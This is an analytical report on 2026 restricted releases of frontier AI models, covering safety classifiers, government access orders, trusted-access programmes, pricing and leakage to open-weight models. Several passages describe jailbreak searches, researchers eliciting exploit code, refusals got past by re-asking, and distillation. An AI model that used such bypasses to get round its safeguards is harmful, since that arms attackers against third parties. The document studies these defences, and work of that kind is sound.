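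By June 9, Anthropic considered its safeguards strong enough to release Fable 5. Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, told Fortune (2026) that this confidence was very much the reason for the timing. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers it and the user gets a notice. The fallback makes a mistaken block less annoying because the user still gets an answer.

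Fable 5's biology filter was much broader than those on earlier models, which blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In tests, Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus, so Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic planned to give some biomedical researchers a version without the biology filter but with the hacking filter. A developer can use this approach to give vetted users only the abilities they need.

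Some users will get round any filter, using techniques called jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities at once. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 without finding one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch attackers before they use them widely. This adds time and effort for attackers but not for most honest customers.

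### The June 2026 government restrictions

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

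The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in later tests by the company, several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested, including the Chinese-developed Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit.

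This version of the replacement argument has better evidence than usual, because Anthropic named the substitutes and checked what they could do. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the government's action had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

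On June 26, the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It did not lift the controls on Fable 5, which has more safeguards, until June 30. Officials presumably trusted a short list of known customers more than filters on a model that anyone could buy. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.

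Anthropic did not choose this outage, so it isn't evidence of voluntary restraint. The company supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol during the same dispute. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited access at the government's request and had told officials who the customers were. It objected to making this process the long-term default, saying that it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and everyone else. An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but officials had not finished designing it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest model, without any law or oversight.

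OpenAI had already concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for hacking defined in the company's safety policy. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still said it was releasing Sol in phases partly because it was uncertain how people might combine the model with other tools. It might therefore have held Sol back briefly without a government request, so the limit of about 20 approved customers is better evidence of government influence than the delay is. AnotherWrapper's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pricing* (2026) dates the general release to July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

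### How trusted access works

OpenAI was already deciding for itself who could use its models for hacking tasks well before the government's request. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes three levels of access. An ordinary customer who asked GPT-5.5 to demonstrate how to exploit a published flaw would get a refusal or safer help. A vetted defender would get the demonstration, but no help running it against a live computer. A smaller group with GPT-5.5-Cyber would get that help too, because its members test the defences of systems they have permission to attack.

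OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking. Customers who passed stricter checks therefore gained permission to use abilities that the ordinary model already had.

From June, OpenAI required individual users of its most permissive models to turn on stronger account security, because a thief who stole a vetted user's password could gain that user's permissions. Organizations could instead confirm that their login systems resisted phishing.

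In July, Google announced that it would offer its security model Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber only to governments and trusted partners, citing the model's potential for both good and harm (Google DeepMind, 2026). In September, the company launched the Fairwind Program with a newer model and more than 650 partners. Flynn (2026) makes the head-start argument in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, saying that early access gives defenders an "adaptation window" before criminals can exploit new capabilities.

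Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the conditions for access. Google checks each organization's security history and ethical record. Members may give access only to their own security staff, must track who uses it, and can't share or resell it. Without the ban on resale, one careless member could sell access to organizations Google had turned away.

A larger programme helps more defenders but creates more chances for access to leak. Suppose each member has a 1-in-1,000 chance of letting an attacker in during a year. The chance of at least one such leak is then about 5% with 50 members and about 48% with 650. Google can lower that risk with stricter checks, but these take longer and may exclude small hospitals and volunteer software maintainers, who have the most to gain.

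Google also restricted access to a general-purpose model. On September 30, it announced Gemini 4 Argon but withheld it from the public (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A very limited group focused on cyber defence would test the model until Google was satisfied that it was robust (Schenck, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on October 13 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google then offered its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to cyber defenders first, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026).

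Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the company's newest scheme, in which security teams apply through one verification programme and life scientists through another. Security teams must also apply to use advanced hacking abilities on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which belong to less capable model classes. Restricting only the most capable class would have left a gap in the controls on hacking, since Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6% on a hacking test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had sold only to vetted customers.

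### Did prices follow risk?

A developer's price can be thought of as

price = cost of serving the model + ordinary profit + risk surcharge

Outsiders see only the total price, so they can't tell whether a high price includes a large surcharge for risk or none. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and cost about the same to run, and Anthropic priced both at $10/$50. If it had been charging for risk, the version that would help with an attack should have had a different price from the version that would not.

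Anthropic didn't mention any charge for risk when it announced the prices. The same surcharge could still be right for both models if vetting Mythos 5's customers left the same risk per token as Fable 5's filters did for the general public, but it is very unlikely that two such different safeguards would leave exactly the same risk.

Developers also kept their prices the same when they opened restricted models to everyone. *Gemini 4 Argon on Vertex AI* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that Argon cost $2/$10 while Google was limiting access, and the price was the same on the day of general release. Sol cost its 20 or so approved customers $5/$30, and the public paid the same in July. The risk posed by the average customer must have changed when access expanded from a short list of partners to millions of strangers, unless the filters exactly offset the difference.

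The later price changes had commercial explanations. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) describes $2/$10 as an introductory rate that would double after November 30. Google therefore charged least for the model when it knew least about how people might misuse it. A company charging for risk would probably have started high and cut the price as it learned more. OpenAI cut the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model by 80% at the end of July. A table in *Sol now costs over 20% less* shows that the company reduced Sol to $4/$20 in August as a promotion.

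Anthropic's restricted models became cheaper as they became more capable. The long programming job in the earlier example would have cost $375 on Mythos Preview, $150 on Mythos 5 and $120 on Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on the hacking test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Falling prices are weaker evidence against a surcharge than identical prices, because serving costs could fall by more than a surcharge rises. For example, if cost and profit together fell from $25 to $6 per million input tokens, a price of $8 could include a new $2 surcharge.

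In a few cases, a more dangerous model did cost more. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models. But Anthropic justified the price by the model's value to the customer, saying that a more intelligent model could finish a task at a lower overall cost. The clearest case is GPT-6-Cyber, at two and a half times the price of GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if the difference were a risk surcharge, the people paying it would be vetted defenders, whose work tends to make outsiders safer.

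Google took the opposite approach with its own security model, which Flynn advertised as running at "a fraction of the operating cost" of ordinary frontier models. Anthropic charges double for faster answers from Mythos 5.2 but has not announced an extra charge for removing the safeguards.

The best evidence that a developer used price to account for effects on outsiders involves benefits rather than harm. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage during the Mythos Preview programme, which would average about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organizations. By Pigou's reasoning, activities that benefit outsiders, such as repairing widely used software, should be subsidized. But companies also commonly offer free usage to win large customers, and some of the partners were among the richest companies in the world. Anthropic's $4 million in donations to open-source security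 organizations is harder to explain as marketing, but it was a much smaller sum.

### Rationing for safety or for lack of computers

At launch, Anthropic included Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks because it expected demand to be very high and hard to predict. The limit had little to do with danger, and Anthropic said it would restore the model to subscriptions when it had enough capacity. The government's order interrupted this plan after three days. When the model returned in July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for one more week and then had to buy credits.

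Anthropic hardly rationed Fable 5, since it mostly replaced a flat fee with a charge for each use. Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day, so an attacker with a credit card could buy as much as anyone else, subject to the same filters. A limit meant for safety would have applied to these customers too, and subscribers could not have paid to remove it.

OpenAI restricted one version of Sol for a similar reason. It offered a much faster version, running on Cerebras chips, only to selected customers while it added capacity. Outsiders can sometimes tell whether a restriction is due to a shortage or a safety concern from how the developer chose its customers. Fairwind members could give access only to their security teams, but customers for the faster version of Sol didn't have to be security teams.

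None of the launch announcements for these models cites safety as the reason for a token cap. This fits the earlier argument that the danger from such models depends more on what they will do for a user than on how much they write. Developers still look at patterns of use. OpenAI, for example, reviews a whole account when its systems flag some of the requests, so a customer could lose access after several flagged requests even if none of them proved much alone.

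### What the developers gave up

Fable 5's filters interrupted few sessions, but they blocked some harmless requests. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After the dispute with the government, it accepted that the filters would mistakenly block even more requests during routine programming.

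Mistaken blocks will outnumber correct ones when attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10 million requests are malicious. A filter that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will block about 200,000 harmless requests. If the developer makes the filter stricter, so that it flags 4% of harmless requests, it might catch the last malicious one but would block another 200,000 harmless ones. If each mistaken block causes 10 cents of inconvenience, the developer has accepted another $20,000 of inconvenience to stop one more malicious request.

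A developer therefore puts an implicit price on risk when it sets the margin, even if it never adds a surcharge. Anthropic widened the margin for a model it considered more dangerous, as the counting standard requires. Nobody outside the company can calculate the price, because Anthropic hasn't published how many attacks it expected the wider margin to stop.

Fallback models and better filters make restrictions less disruptive for customers. Penn told Axios that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to Opus 4.8 at first, but that Anthropic expected this to happen less as testing continued. By November, the filters made little difference on at least one test of scientific research, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of the same model, scored 75.3%. OpenAI's system for Sol could instead pause an answer when a classifier flagged a possible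 serious violation, while a larger model reviewed the conversation. Some honest users therefore had to wait, but might still get what they asked for.

Anthropic also began keeping all business customers' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data for 30 days. An attacker can split a job into many innocent-looking requests, and investigators can recognize the pattern only if they still have the earlier ones. Anthropic said the change "carries real costs for us with customers", but didn't say how large they were. Some banks and hospitals may have rules against letting a supplier store their data. With Mythos 5.2, Anthropic announced a way to run the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, eligible security customers can keep existing exemptions from data storage.

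Safety work also took staff and computers away from other uses. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its hacking safeguards. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 models. At an assumed rental price of $1 to $2 an hour, that computing time would cost roughly $1 million, a small sum for a company its size.

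Delaying sales could cost far more. Anthropic kept Mythos-level abilities off general sale for about two months, and Google held Argon back for 13 days. The government was mainly responsible for Sol's 13-day delay and Fable 5's 19 days offline. In the earlier example of a head start, defenders could repair 100 of 1,000 flaws each month. At that rate, they could repair about 43 in 13 days, so Google's pause could have helped only a little unless defenders worked much faster.

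### Other explanations for the restrictions

Anthropic may have restricted Mythos Preview partly because it was expensive to run. Draft announcements that leaked before the launch described the model as very expensive to serve, and Anthropic did not offer a Mythos-class model to everyone until it could charge less than half the original price. If Anthropic didn't have enough computers to serve more customers, it gave up little by restricting the model.

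But a company that only wanted to save capacity could have kept the price high and sold to anyone who would pay it. Anthropic instead chose organizations that protect important software and offered them free use. Serving costs may have influenced when Anthropic made the model generally available, but they can't explain why it set different rules about who could use it for hacking, restricting Mythos 5 while selling Fable 5, the same underlying model, to everyone.

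Publicity is another possible motive, since calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises its power. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to cynics who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing, and notes that the company released Fable 5 only two months after describing Mythos Preview as too dangerous for the public. Willison defended the original decision to restrict Mythos Preview, because he found the security risks credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

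Anthropic probably benefited from the attention, but publicity doesn't explain everything it did. A company that wanted only headlines could have made the announcement without annoying paying customers with filters and data storage, and it would have had no need to keep vetting Mythos customers in November, long after the news had faded. The warnings also hurt Anthropic politically. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April, said he had created a "cyber weapon" and worried everyone. Two months later, the government took Anthropic's newest models off the market.

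Government pressure explains much of what happened in June, but not the April restriction, which came about two months before the executive order. Sacks's account suggests that Anthropic's warnings helped bring about that pressure. Anthropic's later choices are harder to interpret, because by then the company knew that a reported jailbreak could cost it weeks of sales. It may have widened its filters in July out of concern for outsiders, fear of another order, or both.

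Google's motives are the hardest to separate. By the time it launched Argon, the government had shown that it would intervene, and Google's main rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, had both restricted models of their own. Google had also joined the government's voluntary testing process by the time it announced Carbon, according to TrustList. It may have held these models back because of the danger, because officials expected it to, or because releasing them to everyone at once would have looked reckless after its rivals' restrictions. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists trusted access as a safety measure alongside training, filters and monitoring, but not price.

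## What rivals, customers and attackers did when access was restricted

A restricted release protects outsiders only while attackers can't get similar help elsewhere. Claude Mythos Preview is the best case for measuring how long that protection lasts, because Anthropic restricted access when it launched the model on April 7, 2026, and government testers have since tried the same simulated attacks with rival models.

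### How quickly rivals caught up

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that an updated version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, completed it in three of ten.

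GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview within weeks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking tests into one index, which puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Some early comparisons made the two models look equal because they used an older version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

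CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, reported with AISI that by the summer four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. The best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts, about as often as Mythos Preview. Ordinary customers could therefore buy a model of roughly that ability within about four months of the restricted launch. The four may include Anthropic's own Fable 5. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, which an attacker who bought access would still have had to get past.

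For attackers, the more important date is when they can get a similarly capable model without working filters. That model will probably be open-weight, which means anyone can download it, alter it and run it on their own computers. Its developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that in mid-2026 the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short tasks as an Anthropic model from February, but on simulated networks it only matched one from the previous November.

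In July, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which was better than GLM-5.2 but still well short of Mythos Preview. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average. The difference was larger on a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. The best US models gained full control with 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 did so with none.

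If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one should match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its measured gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the older trend, so if open models follow that trend with a seven-month lag, the wait would be 14 months, until June 2027. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that a later model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier, so there is little sign that the gap was closing quickly.

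Closed models have meanwhile improved. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models, again without their safeguards, had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at it. When an open model eventually matches Mythos Preview, defenders will therefore have better tools than Mythos Preview, provided they can access and use them.

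### Copying by distillation

A rival can catch up sooner by copying a leading model through distillation. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had already identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the hacking results of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model, support such allegations.

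The test results might support the accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's models, because a copy learns only from the answers it sees. If Anthropic's public models refuse to write attacks, a rival that trains on their answers will pick up more general programming skill than hacking skill. But Kimi K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking, so the results can't settle the accusation.

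If the accusation is right, filters keep examples of hacking away from rivals as well as attackers. Selling Mythos Preview to everyone without filters would then have made leakage worse, since rivals could have used its answers to build substitutes sooner. Filtering might also help explain why open models seem to lag further behind at hacking than in general. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at only four months on its index of overall ability.

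### What the restrictions cost in sales

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which is fast for almost any company but was a slowdown for Anthropic. Mowshowitz mentions several possible reasons for the slowdown. Business customers had problems with Fable's 30-day data storage rule, people disliked three of Anthropic's Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and some observers think customers use less AI in the summer. Only the storage rule is a safety measure. Mowshowitz mainly blames the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals', and he expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

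The US government's shutdown of Fable 5 probably explains little of the slowdown. Anthropic restored the model on July 1, the first day of the third quarter, so nearly all the directly lost sales fell in the second quarter. Those losses would make third-quarter growth look faster, unless many customers who left in June stayed away.

Even a large effect from the storage rule would be hard to see in Anthropic's total revenue. If the rule cut third-quarter sales by 5%, revenue without it would have been about $17.7 billion instead of $16.8 billion, and growth about 53% instead of 45%. A better Astra or a slow August could easily produce a difference of that size. Anthropic could get a clearer answer from its own records by comparing customers who can't let a supplier store their data with similar customers who can, before and after June.

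Anthropic's concessions on data storage for Mythos 5.2 customers suggest that the rule did have some downside for the company. Anthropic would have had little reason to make the concessions if hardly anyone had objected.

The evidence that buyers will pay for safety is thin. Anthropic added about $5 billion of quarterly revenue while its best public model had the most cautious filters the company had ever used, so strict filters are compatible with rapid growth. But customers may have bought the model in spite of the filters. Anthropic also reports that an outside partner found Fable 5's safeguards against harmful hacking requests the most robust of any model the partner had tested. Anthropic evidently considers this result worth advertising, but the test doesn't show that anyone paid more because of it.

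Customers want AI that makes them safer. Anthropic said in May that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks since it launched a security tool for businesses. These companies were mostly protecting their own code. That kind of safety is much easier to sell than protection for strangers, as Besley and Ghatak's theory would predict.

Developers competed hard on price during the autumn. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to everyone in October, and at its introductory rate the long programming job from the earlier examples cost $30. Even after the November price cuts, the same job cost $120 on Astra or Mythos 5.2.

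A company that added a surcharge for risk would have gone against this trend. But many customers don't seem to regard these models as close substitutes, since otherwise few would pay $120 when they could pay $30. In the earlier example of two developers, a surcharge drove away few customers when the products were very different. A surcharge of a few dollars on a $120 job might therefore have been affordable, but the $1,100 surcharge for a 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would not have been.

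### What defenders found and fixed

In less than two months, Project Glasswing's partners found the more than ten thousand serious flaws mentioned earlier. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

The Mozilla figure is unusual because it counts fixes. There is no public total for fixes by all the partners, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software without announcing it. Outsiders can follow only a separate part of the work, in which Anthropic scans open-source software and reports flaws to the people who maintain it. The table combines Anthropic's May report, a copy of its public dashboard that Openwall (2026) preserved, and the latest dashboard from Anthropic (2026):

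| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers released 532 patches in a little over five months, or about 100 a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to fix the remaining flaws Anthropic has reported. A patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic doesn't count installations.

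The bottleneck is the number of people available to check and fix the flaws. Security firms had checked only 6,376 of the possible flaws by November. They judged 94.2% of those to be real, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all of its findings.

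Unchecked reports can waste much of a maintainer's time. Of 34 reports from Anthropic, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, found that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, while nine were still awaiting assessment, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). In June, Anthropic had said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

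VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an even lower count of 217 fixed flaws, only 15 of them fixed since September. VulnCheck counted the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public register. Cornelißen explains that the figure of 629 also includes flaws that maintainers patched without replying to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but even the higher count is small compared with the number of reports.

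The security expert Bruce Schneier is also sceptical, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he calls Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, because publishing them would help attackers, but outsiders then have to take much of its account on trust.

### Would defenders have found the flaws anyway?

Even a complete count of fixes would not show how much the restricted release achieved, because nobody knows what the same defenders would have done without it. Epoch AI found that the number of newly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Mythos Preview arrived at the same time as up to $100 million in free usage, so the rise may be due to extra searching rather than a better model.

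A fair comparison would give two models the same budget and the same code. Mozilla offers a rough substitute, having found over ten times more flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview than it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, although it may also have searched harder. But in the curl project, where maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview's first search found only one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The newer model may help much less where defenders have already used older ones thoroughly.

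According to VulnCheck, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. If other people found many of these flaws independently, some would have been fixed without Anthropic, and attackers might have found them too.

Epoch AI is more confident that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws than in finding them. This makes the restriction look better designed than it does from the counts of fixes. Defenders can do much of their searching with older public models, but an attacker who has found a flaw still has to turn it into a working attack, so Anthropic had most reason to keep the skill of exploiting flaws from attackers. Limited access did cause defenders some loss, because a model that can demonstrate an attack raises fewer false alarms.

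### What attackers used

Attackers became more active even without Mythos Preview. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

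Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen at least sevenfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the counts don't separate these from other breaches, and one flaw in a popular product can cause hundreds of breaches at once.

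Lower running costs and weak refusals, as well as availability, make open models attractive to attackers. AISI estimated that one long run against a simulated network cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus models, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, AISI usually got past the refusal by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. A surcharge on Anthropic's models would only have made these alternatives cheaper by comparison.

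The autumn attacks are good evidence that attackers use whatever substitutes they can get, but much weaker evidence that restrictions pushed them to those substitutes, because a gang that chose a $1.19 run might never have paid for Mythos Preview. The lack of new methods is consistent with restrictions keeping the most advanced abilities out of attackers' hands, but also with the simpler explanation that old methods still worked well enough.

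VulnCheck's data on exploited flaws are similarly ambiguous. Of 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic, it knows of only two that attackers have used. Defenders may have repaired the others in time, or the flaws may have been of little use to attackers.

Resold access is a different problem from leakage. If a customer sells a gang the use of a legitimate account, the gang is still using the developer's restricted model, and the restriction has removed less risk than the developer thought. Better account checks can reduce resale, but they can't stop a gang from using a model it has already downloaded.

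### A plausible range for leakage

The tests allow a rough estimate of leakage using the earlier formula, which multiplies the share of dangerous use that moves to a substitute model by the substitute's relative riskiness. Nobody has measured that share, but 50% to 90% is a reasonable assumption, since determined criminals would mostly look for another model and curious amateurs often would not.

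In July, Kimi K3 was probably the best available substitute without effective safeguards. It completed The Last Ones about a sixth as often as Mythos Preview, but on average it got about 60% as far as the best US models. If it was between a sixth and 60% as risky as Mythos Preview, leakage was between 8% and 54%. For attacks that depend on turning a browser flaw into full control of a computer, the tests suggest leakage was near zero.

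Once an open model matches Mythos Preview, it could be as risky or riskier, because it is cheap and nobody can monitor its users. If it is 1 to 1.5 times as risky, which is also an assumption, leakage would be between 50% and 135%. Leakage could exceed 100% if attackers who might have used a monitored model had learned to rely on one that nobody can switch off.

Anthropic's restriction therefore probably did the most good in the months before such a match. Judging by Kimi K3's results and the older trend, that period lasts roughly four to 14 months. At about 100 patches a month, open-source maintainers would fix 400 to 1,400 flaws in that time, compared with the more than 5,000 that Anthropic has already reported to them.
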